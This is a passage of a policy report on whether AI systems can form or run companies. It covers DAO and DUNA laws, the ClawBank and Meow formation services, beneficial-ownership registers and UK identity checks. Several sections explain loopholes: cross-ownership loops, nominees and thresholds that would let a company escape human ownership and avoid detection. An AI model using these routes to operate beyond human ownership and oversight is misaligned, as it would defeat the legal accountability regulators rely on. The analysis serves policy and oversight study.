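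A DUNA may run a profitable business, but it must use the profits for its nonprofit purpose and cannot pay them out as dividends. It may pay members reasonable compensation, including for voting. The ban on dividends would deter most human founders, but it would matter much less to a program that had no owner to pay and only needed to cover its own costs. Unlike a DAO LLC, a DUNA may also make its blockchain software "fully immutable", meaning that nobody can change it.

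The membership requirement is the main obstacle. The act calls a member a "person", which under Wyoming's general definition includes companies. A founder might therefore try to form and enroll one hundred LLCs, for about $10,000 in filing fees. But a court could well find that one hundred companies controlled by a single program had not joined "by mutual consent". A founder could also take the slower route of recruiting one hundred people who had no interest in how the program ran the business, much as Bayern imagined for an LLC with 1,000 members.

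### Other states and the Marshall Islands

The other US laws vary in how much they change. Vermont's lets a company register as a "blockchain-based LLC" if blockchain technology plays a material part in its business, so an AI-run firm that used no blockchain would not qualify. The law does not mention DAOs, according to a brief by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2025). Tennessee treats DAOs as LLCs, and The Race to the Bottom reports that the state has copied the main restrictions in Wyoming's supplement. Utah created a separate form, the limited liability decentralized organization. New Hampshire has a DAO act, but in mid-2025 the state was still looking for a contractor to set up the registry.

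The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country that has long registered foreign shipping companies, passed the *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* (2022), which treats DAOs as domestic LLCs. Founders had to declare whether their DAO was member managed or algorithmically managed, according to Blockworks' *The Marshall Islands Wants Money-making DAOs To Call It Home* (2022). Wyoming had abolished that choice a few months earlier. A private firm, MIDAO, oversees the registry.

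Unlike Wyoming, the Marshall Islands checks identities. Members with at least 25 percent of the governance rights must provide their real name, address and passport information, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. Five members with 20 percent each would all fall below that threshold. However, the country's *Beneficial Ownership Regulations, 2023* cover any human who "ultimately owns or controls" an entity, which could include one person behind all five.

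The table compares the three forms whose rules differ most.

| Form | Members | Human control and identity | What the registry receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC | At least one, which can be a company | A human must be in control; the 2021 form asks for no identity document | Agent, addresses, contact person and smart-contract identifier |
| Wyoming DUNA | At least 100 | No identity check at creation | Nothing at creation |
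| Marshall Islands DAO LLC | Any number | Name, address and passport information from members with 25 percent or more of governance rights | A statement of how the DAO is managed, as well as the identity information |

### How many organizations have used these laws?

Few DAOs registered under these laws in the first years. About 500 had registered in Wyoming by October 2022, roughly one a day since the law took effect, according to The Race to the Bottom, which cites the Secretary of State. In July 2022, the law firm Kramer Levin (2022) found fewer than five registrations in Tennessee. It also found that none of the best-known DAOs had used the new state legal forms, and warned that nobody could tell how many of the registered entities were active DAOs.

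The Race to the Bottom compares Wyoming's 500 registered companies with an estimate of 5,000 DAOs in the United States, which would put about a tenth of them in Wyoming. That share is generous because it assumes that every registered company was a real DAO. The article adds that many of the companies were not complying with the supplement's requirements, so even firms that chose to register as DAOs did not reliably supply the required information.

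Fortune (2024) described the 2021 law as a failure. Miles Jennings, general counsel of the cryptocurrency investor a16z crypto, said one reason was that membership interests in an LLC generally count as securities, which brings further regulation. Fortune also pointed to the Corporate Transparency Act, because a DAO with hundreds of thousands of members could not have reported them all. FinCEN's later exemption removed the reporting obstacle but not the securities one.

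Demand for ordinary Wyoming companies is much stronger than for DAO LLCs. The state ranked sixth in the country by total number of new businesses in May 2026, according to an interview by Wyoming Public Media (2026). The interviewee credited the lack of a state income tax, the $100 starting cost and the state's limited demands for personal information. A DAO LLC had the same filing fee, so the fee does not explain the difference in demand.

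These figures are weak evidence about AI-run firms, because the registration counts date from 2022, when AI systems could not have run most businesses. They are better evidence about voluntary labels, because Wyoming founders could choose between an ordinary LLC and a special form that required more disclosure, and relatively few chose the special form. If a state created an optional category for AI-run firms on similar terms, most of those firms would probably not use it.

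## Has an AI agent formed a company, and where was a human still needed?

On May 1, 2026, a small software project called ClawBank announced that its AI agent, Manfred, had formed a company of its own. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. The announcement does not establish that the company has no human owner, which would make it a real case of what Bayern and LoPucki described. Other firms now sell company formation through AI agents to the public, but the best documented of these services still require a human to prove their identity.

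### What ClawBank announced

ClawBank said that Manfred had applied to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a tax number and held an insured US bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet, according to Griffin's *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (2026). *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from BlockEden.xyz, a firm that sells blockchain services, adds that Manfred filled in the tax form online, received the number in seconds and planned to start trading cryptocurrency by the end of May. The post also claims that no human signed the founding documents. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder of Kent, Ohio, calls the result a "zero-human company".

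The news site CoinDesk carried the story the same day. TradeBytes (2026), a rewrite of CoinDesk's report, attributes the claim of a first to Conder, who qualified it with "to the company's knowledge". Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* says that Manfred had "purportedly" formed a company without direct human intervention. These reports repeat ClawBank's account, so they do not confirm it independently.

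Even the type of company is unclear. Conder called it a corporation, while BlockEden.xyz calls it an LLC and doesn't name the bank or the state of formation. The state filing would show the company's type and where it was formed, and might show who signed.

If Conder used Ohio, his home state, the papers should name at least one person. Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to sign an LLC's articles, and the company's registered agent must sign an acceptance. A program is not a person, so the signer would have to be Conder, a company or someone at a filing service, even if software typed the signature.

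### Whose name goes on the tax form?

According to BlockEden.xyz, the "responsible party" on Form SS-4, the application for a tax number, must be a human who has a taxpayer number and ultimate effective control over the company. The IRS will not knowingly issue a tax number if the responsible party is a company or a program. The designer in Ohio would qualify even if an AI system made every daily decision, as long as she could replace it. A nominee who lent her name but had no control over the company would not qualify.

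No human controls A or B in Bayern's cross-ownership arrangement, so nobody would qualify to sign for their tax numbers. The founder could presumably get around this by applying while she was still the owner and withdrawing afterwards. But if A later formed a third company, no human could truthfully sign for its tax number.

According to BlockEden.xyz, either ClawBank named Conder or another human on Manfred's form, and the IRS has that person on record as the one in control, or the form contained a statement that the IRS would consider inaccurate. BlockEden.xyz does not know which is true. It also suggests that Manfred has a problem under the Corporate Transparency Act, but more than a year earlier FinCEN had exempted US companies from reporting.

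If Manfred really got its tax number in seconds, ClawBank's application probably named a human with a US Social Security number, since an AI system has none. Online applicants receive their tax number immediately, according to Stripe's *How to register a business in the US*. But founders without a Social Security number ordinarily wait four to eight weeks, according to a press release from doola (2026), a company that forms businesses for clients.

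The same speed makes it unlikely that an official checked who controlled the company. The IRS may automatically compare the human's name with the taxpayer number, but a match would show only that the human exists. A tax number is therefore poor evidence that the government has accepted an AI system as a founder, or that the named human is in charge. Manfred's bank should have checked more strictly, since it would normally have asked for a human's identity documents.

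### Did Conder sign as guarantor?

*An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, a post on the personal blog Rentier Digital, claims that Conder "signed as legal guarantor for the LLC" and would be liable if the company broke a contract or injured someone. The post cites no document for this, so the claim should count as unconfirmed.

The description is also legally odd. A guarantor promises to pay another party's debt, usually to a particular lender or landlord, and forming an LLC does not require one. A guarantee that covered every contract and injury would give up most of the protection that an LLC offers its owner. The blogger may have misdescribed a more ordinary role, such as organizer, owner or responsible party. Or the bank may have wanted a personal guarantee from someone, which would be normal for a new business.

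Whether Conder owns the company matters more. Manfred cannot be a member under the LLC statutes discussed earlier, so either the member is a human or another company, or the LLC has no members. A founder would have to set up a memberless LLC or cross-ownership deliberately, and BlockEden.xyz and Rentier Digital mention neither arrangement. BlockEden.xyz compares Manfred's company to a one-owner LLC with "a robotic operator", which is the most likely reading. Manfred would then be managing the company for a human owner, though only the operating agreement could confirm this.

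### What Manfred did next

In July, ClawBank and Shodai, which makes software for agreements, announced that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo, according to the cryptocurrency outlet Unchained. The contract combined ordinary legal text with code that could carry out its terms. Conder said he had told the agents only to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something".

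According to the companies themselves, the agents chose what to trade and agreed on the price and deadline. But a human had told them to make a deal, and both agents were ClawBank's, so the sale is weak evidence that an outside business would deal with such a company. Unchained mentions Manfred's formation in May but does not report whether it ever began to trade.

### How the commercial services work

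Meow, a financial technology company in San Francisco, began offering formation through AI agents on May 28. Its launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026), promises a company, a bank account, a card and a first invoice from one conversation. Crawford (2026), in *Form Your LLC in Claude*, describes forming a Delaware LLC this way on Meow's own blog:

1. Crawford pastes in a prompt, and the agent asks what type of company he wants, in which state, under what name and with which beneficial owner.
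2. He proves his identity on his phone with a Social Security number, a driver's license and a selfie. Plaid, an outside firm, checks them and tells the agent only that he has passed.
3. The agent files with Delaware and then applies for the tax number.
4. The agent applies for a bank account, using Crawford's answers about where the money comes from.
5. Meow's partner bank reviews the application and opens the account.
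6. The agent issues a card with a $5,000 monthly limit and sends an invoice.

Crawford calls the identity check the "only human-touch step", but he also made the choices in the first step and answered the bank's questions. The customer who received the invoice was a friend who had agreed to it. Crawford doesn't mention paying for the formation, though Meow's formation partner charges a fee. A founder who forms a corporation and receives stock that she earns over time must also sign a tax election and mail it herself.

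In Crawford's walkthrough, the agent starts the identity check and the human completes it, although the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* reported that an agent could "complete" the check from a single prompt. Meow's agents also cannot make payments on their own until the account holder changes the settings.

Naïve, which sells software for running businesses with AI agents, made a similar claim on May 2, the day after ClawBank's announcement. In *Introducing /llc*, Dorje (2026) promised that an agent could form an LLC "in one call", meaning a single request from one program to another. But in doola's press release of August 20, Naïve's technology chief says forming an LLC was the one business task its agents couldn't do until they could use doola's service. That service was due to launch on June 1, so the May post seems to have been premature.

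In the process Naïve now describes in *Introducing /formation*, every founder must first pass an identity check. The agent then submits the company's details and receives a payment link, and the human operator pays $249. The agent can send the filing to doola only after that payment. Naïve's service still needs a human founder, although Naïve objects that older formation services all need one "in the loop".

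Naïve says an AI agent can legally form a company if the party behind the filing is "a properly verified human or entity". Under that wording, one company could found another, but the responsible-party rule would still require a human's name on the new company's tax form.

Labasky's *Clawprint*, a smaller service, is the most open about the human's role. It offers each agent its own Wyoming DAO LLC. A human "sponsor" legally owns the company and passes the identity check, and an operating agreement delegates authority to the agent. The sponsor must be a US citizen or resident with a Social Security number. ClawHub, which distributes Clawprint's software, has flagged the software as suspicious, so these terms show what Clawprint offers rather than what it has delivered.

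### Price and time

| Service | What a human must do | Price per company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meow | Answer questions; show identity documents and a selfie | Roughly $400 to $500, probably plus state fees | Under 15 minutes in Delaware; 24 to 72 hours longer in other states |
| Naïve, with doola | Pass an identity check (every founder); pay | $249, including state fees | Two to six weeks for the tax number if the founder has no Social Security number |
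| Clawprint | Pass an identity check; act as legal owner | About $150, then about $10 a month | 3 to 10 days |

These are the companies' own figures, and Meow's fifteen minutes is somewhat doubtful. Meow's *Stripe Atlas Alternatives in 2026* (2026) refers readers to a "time-stamped" record of the process, but Crawford's walkthrough gives no times. Crawford also calls the tax number the "variable step", and the bank account cannot open until that number arrives.

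Agents have not made formation cheap. All three services cost more than the $110 that Delaware charges a founder who files for herself, although they include work she would otherwise do or buy separately. Meow puts its price in the same range as that of Stripe Atlas, an older web-based service. *Lovie launches $20 company formation service via terminal and API* (Aydin) describes a service that may be cheaper, which forms a company in Delaware or Wyoming in about two minutes for $20. That is less than either state's filing fee, so the founder presumably pays the fee separately, unless Lovie is losing money on each company.

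The larger saving is in the founder's time. Meow says that the older services can also get a simple Delaware filing back the same day, but that opening a bank account then takes another one to five business days. With an agent, the founder answers a few questions and can do something else while the applications go through.

### How many companies have agents formed?

There appears to be no public count of companies formed by AI agents. doola reports more than 22,000 founders as customers, but that total covers all its services, most of which do not involve AI agents. BlockEden.xyz speculated in May that the number of LLCs formed by agents might grow from one to a thousand within a year. State records are unlikely to provide a count either. Delaware does not require a certificate of formation to disclose whether a human or a program prepared it, so a company formed through Meow would look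 like any other new LLC.

The companies seem to expect customers to form more than one LLC, since their marketing encourages it. Naïve suggests customers "spawn a fleet of single-purpose LLCs" and proposes a disposable one for a risky experiment. In *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026), Meow recommends a separate company for each agent once an operator runs two or more that earn or spend money separately. One reason is limited liability, which protects the operator's other companies only if she keeps each one's money and records separate. An agent tricked by a fraudster can also empty only its own company's account. The operator also avoids dividing shared costs among the agents.

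Crawford claims that the time and cost of forming an LLC "went to zero" on the day of Meow's launch, but Meow's own price comparison, published two days earlier, shows that forming one still costs money. At the prices and speed Meow quotes, forming ten companies would take about two and a half hours and ten identity checks, and would cost $4,000 to $5,000, probably plus state fees. A business with ten profitable agents could afford that, but it is a lot to spend on ten untested ideas.

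In Crawford's plan, the operator owns a parent company that wholly owns each agent's LLC. The agent does the paperwork to form the LLC and may then manage it, but a human owns it throughout. Clawprint's sponsors are in the same position as the operator. These services therefore produce the first two situations set out at the start, in which AI files papers for a human or manages a human's company.

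## Would a register of beneficial owners reveal a company controlled by AI?

A register of beneficial owners could expose a company that no human owns if companies must report who controls them as well as who owns them, and someone checks the reports. It probably would not expose a human-owned company that AI manages, because the owner would truthfully give her own name and the usual forms don't require her to say how she makes decisions. In the United States, where the legal case for ownerless companies is strongest, the federal government no longer collects ownership reports from any company formed in the country.

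### The two usual tests

Most registers use two tests to decide which humans count as beneficial owners. The ownership test covers anyone whose share of the company reaches a threshold, often 25 percent. The control test covers anyone who directs the company in some other way, such as by holding the right to appoint most of the board. The designer in Ohio meets both tests as her company's sole member, whether or not an AI system runs the business.

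The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Under its Recommendation 24, each country should ensure that its authorities can quickly obtain adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about who owns and controls companies. Since a revision in 2022, a country must keep this information in a register or have an equally efficient alternative. Each country sets its own ownership threshold, up to a maximum of 25 percent. If no human reaches the threshold, the search turns to anyone who controls the company by other means. If there is no such person, the record names the company's senior managing official.

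The United Kingdom has had a public register of "people with significant control" since 2016. A human qualifies by holding more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, by having the right to appoint or remove a majority of its board, or by otherwise exercising significant influence or control over it. A company with no such person states that it has none, rather than naming a manager.

A European Union regulation that applies from July 10, 2027 sets the ownership threshold at 25 percent or more and adds a separate control test. The European Commission can lower the threshold for riskier kinds of company, normally to 15 percent or less. A company that finds no beneficial owner must declare this, explain why, and list its senior managers.

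The table also includes two American rules: the Corporate Transparency Act as FinCEN first applied it, and the rule for banks.

| Rule | Ownership test | Control test | If no human meets either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF Recommendation 24 | A threshold of at most 25% | Control by other means | Name the senior managing official |
| UK register | More than 25% | Power over the board, or significant influence or control | State that there is no such person |
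| EU regulation, from July 2027 | 25% or more | Control through ownership or by other means | Declare it, explain why, and name the senior managers |
| Corporate Transparency Act, 2024 rules | 25% or more | Substantial control, which includes every senior officer | No provision, since FinCEN expected every company to have someone |
| US rule for banks | 25% or more | One human with significant responsibility for management | Not applicable, since the company must always name a manager |

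The last column matters most for a company that software controls. If the rules accept a senior manager's name in place of an owner's, a founder can appoint a human manager who follows the program's decisions, and the entry will look ordinary. The UK's statement that nobody qualifies is more useful to an investigator because it shows that the register names no owner, but it is weak evidence of AI control, since a family business with five equal owners would file the same statement. The EU's approach seems the best of these at revealing AI control, because the company has to explain why it has no owner to name.

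### Following a chain of owners

Indirect ownership is harder to test because there may be several companies between the human and the firm. Suppose a human owns 40 percent of company A, and A owns 50 percent of company B. The usual method multiplies the shares along the chain, so the human's stake in B is 0.40 × 0.50, or 20 percent. With a 25 percent threshold, a register that used only the ownership test would not name her as a beneficial owner of B.

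She may still control B. If thousands of small investors hold the other 60 percent of A, her 40 percent will probably decide most of A's votes. Through A, she can then block any decision in B that needs a majority, and can run B if the owners of the other half are divided or passive. The control test is meant to catch her. Under the EU regulation, if she controls A and A holds at least 25 percent of B, she is a beneficial owner of B whatever the multiplication gives.

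Longer chains widen the gap between ownership and control. A human who owns 60 percent of one company, which owns 60 percent of a second, which owns 60 percent of a third, can outvote everyone else at each level, but her indirect stake in the third company is only 21.6 percent.

Under the UK's Companies Act, a human with a majority stake in A counts as holding all the shares that A holds. If she owned 51 percent of A and A owned 26 percent of B, the UK would credit her with the full 26 percent of B, rather than the roughly 13 percent that multiplication would give. In the original example, her 40 percent of A is not a majority, so she would normally have no indirect holding in B. If both companies were British, however, B's entry would name A and A's entry would name her, so a reader could still trace B to her.

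### When two companies own each other

When companies own each other, the chain of ownership never reaches a human. A general way to handle such loops is to add the stakes a human holds directly to those she holds through other companies. The equation is u = d + Cu, where u lists her total stake in each company, d lists her direct stakes, and C is a table of the stakes the companies hold in each other.

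Suppose that A and B wholly own each other and no human holds a direct stake, so d is zero. Let a be the human's total stake in A and b her total stake in B. The equations are:

- a = 0 + b
- b = 0 + a

Any equal values of a and b solve the equations. The human could own 0, 20 or 100 percent of both companies, and so could anyone else. The equations have a unique solution only if the matrix I − C can be inverted (I is the identity matrix), and here it can't. A computer that repeated the calculation starting from zero would stay at zero and report no owner. That is the right practical answer because nothing in the structure leads to a human, but the equations alone do not establish it.

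A very small human stake changes the result completely. Suppose the founder keeps 1 percent of A, B holds the other 99 percent, and A owns all of B. The equations become:

- a = 0.01 + 0.99b
- b = a

Replacing b with a in the first line gives 0.01a = 0.01, so a is 1, and the method assigns the founder 100 percent of both companies. Tracing the ownership step by step gives the same total. She has 1 percent of A directly, a further 0.99 percent through the loop, slightly less on the next trip around it, and so on. These amounts add up to 100 percent, but her total passes 25 percent only after 28 trips around the loop, so anyone who stopped after a few steps would record her as a minor investor.

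The 100 percent figure is a reasonable measure of who could ultimately receive the profits, because she is the only human with any claim to them, but it is a poor measure of control. If members vote in proportion to their stakes, B casts 99 percent of the votes in A. If both operating agreements defer to a program, she cannot outvote it. Neither kind of register would list the program. One based only on direct holdings would also miss her, while one based on solving the equations would list her as the full owner of two companies she could not direct.

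A founder could also use the loop to keep every human below the threshold. If B held 95 percent of A and five people held 1 percent each, the method would give each person 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 20 percent. With a 25 percent threshold, the register would then list no one, although the five together own everything.

If a register applies only ownership thresholds and lists no human above 25 percent, many humans could own small shares or no human could own any. A human above 25 percent might also have no say in the business. Searching for ownership loops would be more useful. This means following each company's owners until the trail ends at a human or returns to a company already on it. A computer can do this easily if both companies in a two-company loop are in the same register and have reported their owners truthfully. But if one of them was formed somewhere that doesn't record members, such as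 Delaware, the trail ends at that company and nobody can see the loop.

### Who can read the register?

A supplier or journalist can spot a suspicious structure only with access to the data. A 2018 EU directive required member states to open their registers to the public, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement on November 22, 2022. The case began in Luxembourg, where company owners objected to having their details online. The court held that public access seriously interfered with privacy and data protection, and went beyond what was necessary and proportionate to fight money laundering. Several countries then closed or restricted their registers, though the authorities kept their access.

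A 2024 EU directive gives access to registers of beneficial owners to people who can show a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaign groups that work on financial crime. Member states had to put these access rules into national law by July 10, 2026, and have until July 10, 2027 for most of the directive's other rules.

The ruling did not change what companies must report, so the authorities can still look for ownerless companies. But detection now depends more on officials who have a reason to look. Outsiders are less likely to come across two companies that own each other if they first have to explain why they want to see a particular entry.

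### How the United States ended reporting

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to create a register for investigators that was closed to the public. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that FinCEN's rules took effect at the start of 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. The rules exempted businesses with more than twenty full-time US employees and more than $5 million in US sales, but an AI-run firm with few employees would not have qualified for this exemption.

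Under these rules, neither of Bayern's cross-owned companies, A and B, would have had a human owner to report, and a program is not an individual who can exercise "substantial control". Companies also had to report changes within thirty days, so both would have had to update the register after the designer withdrew. A founder who wanted to hide the arrangement would have had to file a false report or none.

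Federal courts in Texas blocked the reporting duty nationwide in late 2024 and early 2025, and it resumed on February 18, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Two weeks later the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Corporate Transparency Act against US citizens or domestic companies. FinCEN exempted them in an interim rule later that month, and its *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) made the exemption final on August 14, 2026.

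Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction must still report, and only about their non-US owners. Bisanz and colleagues put the number of companies still covered under the interim rule at about 20,000. Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026) describes an argument by the states now suing the Treasury that even these companies can easily avoid reporting by creating an American subsidiary to do their US business. The exemption depends on where a company was formed, so a Delaware LLC with a foreign owner, or with no human owner, does not have to report.

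### The Treasury's reasons and the objections

The act lets the U.S. Treasury exempt a class of companies if it finds that collecting their reports is not in the public interest and would be of no great help to law enforcement and national security agencies. In the department's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the rule as relief from "a burdensome reporting requirement for millions of law-abiding business owners" and said it would not compromise national security.

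The point about burden is reasonable for most small businesses, whose owners are usually easy to find. It is much weaker for a company whose members are other companies, yet the exemption covers every domestic entity. An exemption limited to companies with a single human owner would have relieved many small businesses while still requiring A and B to report.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, 2026, arguing that Congress never authorized FinCEN to exempt more than 99.9 percent of the companies covered by the act, and that FinCEN did not adequately explain why it abandoned its earlier findings, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). In the interim rule, the Treasury acknowledged that ending domestic reporting could lead to illegal activity, according to Land Line. The Treasury said it had taken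 this into account, but the states complain that it never explained how.

*Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) lists Delaware and Nevada, two states known for attracting company formations, among the plaintiffs. Delaware is therefore asking the federal government to collect information that its own registry does not require. County attorneys from Arizona and Minnesota have also told a federal court in Washington, D.C., that the exemption is illegal, according to *Corporate Transparency Unwind Is Illegal, County Attys Say* (Pinner, 2026).

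FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has already collected. It had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before the interim rule, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion article that quotes the official documents. That is less than half the number of companies the original rule covered, though the court orders had repeatedly suspended the deadline. FinCEN justifies the deletion on grounds of privacy, information security and public trust. The states reply that deletion would break federal record-keeping rules and could destroy evidence of unsolved crimes.

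FinCEN expects to delete the data all at once, except for filings made after February 10, 2027. It first asked the National Archives for authority to dispose of the reports, and public comment on that request closed on November 30, 2026. Pycraft had found no decision by December 1. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether any deletion has begun. The states have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case continues.

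### Could the American register come back?

The Corporate Transparency Act remains law. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress had the power to pass it, reasoning that the act regulates economic activity "by effectively prohibiting anonymous business dealings". The court also rejected the claim that the required reports were an unreasonable search, according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality Of Corporate Transparency Act*.

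On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Corporate Transparency Act, one from the National Federation of Independent Business and others, and one from a second small-business association, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). Some legal summaries from August, which describe a petition as pending, are now out of date. The court's refusal does not endorse the Eleventh Circuit's ruling, but it leaves that ruling in place.

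A later administration could therefore restore domestic reporting without a new act of Congress. The government acknowledged this in its brief to the Supreme Court, according to National Law Review (2026). If FinCEN has deleted the old reports by then, the register would restart with almost no information on domestic companies, and existing companies would have to file again.

International reviewers at FATF (2026) also pressed the United States for change in an evaluation published on December 1, after a visit in March. Pycraft reports that FATF rated the country "Low" for the effectiveness of its measures on company ownership, as it had in 2016, and "partially compliant" with Recommendation 24. Low is the worst of four effectiveness ratings, and Canada received no Low ratings in its own 2026 evaluation, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026). FATF asked the United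 States to make ownership information on domestic companies available to federal authorities, and gave it three years to carry out the most important recommendations. It also placed the country in "enhanced follow-up", which requires more intensive progress reports but is not FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.

The evaluation still gave the US one of the top two ratings on nine of eleven measures of effectiveness, and ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that federal authorities won 6,441 individual convictions for money laundering between 2021 and 2025. So investigators can find the people behind a company when they have a reason to look. FATF's criticism was that scattered and slow information prevents a "systematic and proactive approach". Finding ownerless companies would require one, because a company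 that pays its bills gives investigators no reason to look into it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on tax and economic policy, reached a similar conclusion in June. It found the US only partially compliant with its duty to make ownership information available, partly because of a "deficient" definition of beneficial owners in tax filings (Pinner, 2026, *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency*). The responsible party on a tax form is therefore a poor replacement for the register.

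### What banks still have to ask

The August 2026 rule left in place banks' separate duty to identify companies' owners. When a company opens its first account, the bank must identify every human who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of the company, and one human with significant responsibility for managing it, such as a chief executive.

A company may have no human who meets the ownership test, but it must always name a manager. A and B could not open accounts honestly unless some human had a real management role. They could try to satisfy the bank by hiring a manager, but if the operating agreement left every decision to the program, that person's responsibility would be mostly nominal. The bank would have to read the agreement to discover this, which the rule does not generally require.

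The bank must verify that the named humans are who they claim to be. It does not have to prove that they own or manage the company, and can normally rely on what the company tells it unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that information. A company could therefore pass the check by naming a real person and misstating that person's role.

FinCEN's February 2026 order created another opportunity. Previously, banks generally had to identify a company's owners each time it opened an account, though they could reuse earlier information if the customer confirmed that nothing had changed, according to Mondaq's *More Is Not Always Better* (2026). Suppose the designer opens an account as sole member of A, then arranges for A and B to own each other and withdraws as a member. If A later opened a second account at the same bank, the bank would have had to ask about A's owners under the old rule,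 but now it can usually skip that question.

The bank rule will probably change again. The Corporate Transparency Act requires FinCEN to revise it, and Morrison Foerster reports that FinCEN can now return to that work. Relaxing the duty further would weaken the most important remaining ownership check on the ordinary route. The rule applies to banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and some futures firms, but generally not to money transmitters, which include many cryptocurrency exchanges. An AI-run firm that accepted payment only in cryptocurrency might never be asked who owns it.

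### From a name on a form to a limit on companies

A register can collect names without verifying them. Pycraft notes that FATF found the US reporting system did not check the information companies submitted. Suppose a founder pays a student to appear as the sole member of company A. A register that only collected names would list the student, and an identity check of the kind the UK now requires would confirm that the student exists. To discover that the student is a nominee, someone would have to examine who receives the company's profits and who gives the instructions.

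Officials could not do this by hand for every new company. FATF counted more than 5 million company formation filings in the United States in 2025, or about 20,000 per working day, according to the Turkish news report *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor* (2026). Officials would have to focus on companies that looked suspicious, and a firm with one named owner and regular payments would not stand out.

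The law might not treat the student as a nominee. The Corporate Transparency Act's definition of a beneficial owner excludes anyone who acts as a nominee "on behalf of another individual", and a program is not an individual. If no human directed the program, the student could arguably be the beneficial owner under the act, and the report would be accurate even though software made every decision.

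Timing also limits how much a register can slow the founding of companies. Under the American rules, a new company reported its owners after it was formed, so a missing or false report could lead to penalties but could not prevent the founding. In the UK, founders must include details of people with significant control in their application to form the company. An incomplete application can therefore delay a founding, but a truthful statement that nobody qualifies is not a reason to refuse the application.

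Neither approach would stop the designer from forming a hundred companies, but a register could show that she owns them all. A state would need to know this to enforce a cap on companies per owner. It would also need more than her name to identify her, because other people could share that name and she could use a different one.

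## Do identity checks reduce the number of new companies?

Identity checks can reduce the number of new companies for a few weeks, but the evidence for a lasting reduction is weak. The best test is the United Kingdom, where the company registry, Companies House, made the checks compulsory on November 18, 2025. According to press reports, weekly registrations fell by around 30 percent, but the official total for that quarter was higher than a year earlier. The checks will probably restrain AI-run firms even less than other firms, because a person who has passed once can serve many companies.

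### Who has to verify, and how?

The duty covers company directors and the people with significant control listed on the UK's ownership register. It also covers members of limited liability partnerships, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). New directors must verify their identity before they can take up the role. This rule also applies to directors of a company being founded, and that is the only part of the duty that can directly affect the founding rate. Existing directors had up to a year, and generally had to verify by the time their company filed its next confirmation statement, an annual form that confirms its details.

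*Making identity verification simple, secure and trusted* (Companies House, 2025) describes three ways to verify an identity: using a phone app, answering security questions online, or entering the details of a photo ID online and then visiting a Post Office. The app takes less than two and a half minutes on average. Companies House (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the service is free. It accepts biometric passports from any country.

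Accountants and other authorized firms can carry out the check instead, usually for a fee. Maples Group, one of these firms, says in *Streamlining Companies House ID Verification* that its service takes less than ten minutes. Maples, which sells a competing service, also says some clients found the government's process "quite arduous". In the registry's own survey, 86 percent of users called the process straightforward.

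Suppose the designer in Ohio also wants a British company. She could probably verify her identity from home with her US passport. Companies House would then give her a personal code. She would enter the code and a short statement for each role she holds in a company.

Corporate directors and corporate owners do not yet have to verify their identity, so an AI-run firm may need to verify only the one human director that UK law requires.

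Sources conflict on whether people who file documents on a company's behalf must already verify their identity. Companies House's statistical release *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026) lists them among those covered since November 2025, and so does Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions*. But Companies House (2026) names only directors and people with significant control when describing the compliance figures, and the duty on filers now appears to start no earlier than November 2027. Until it does, a founder can let an AI agent submit the papers without a separate check on who or what sent them.

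### The 30 percent fall

New UK company registrations fell after identity checks began, from 18,199 in the week before to fewer than 13,000 in each of the five weeks before Christmas, according to Times figures cited in Sumsub's *UK Company Registrations Fall Sharply After New Anti-Fraud Rules Take Effect* (2025). Sumsub, which sells identity checks, interpreted the drop as a sign that many fraudulent companies had been registering before.

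The week before the checks is a poor baseline, because many founders hurried to register before the deadline. Mobunti, a firm that helps clients market to new companies, counted more than 4,600 new companies on November 17, the last day without checks, compared with a usual 2,500 to 3,000 a day (*November 18th 2025 starts off slowly*, 2025). The rush had begun the previous week, when Mobunti counted 16,514 new companies, 13.1 percent above its average (*10th to 16th Nov 2025 Company Formation Statistics*, 2025).

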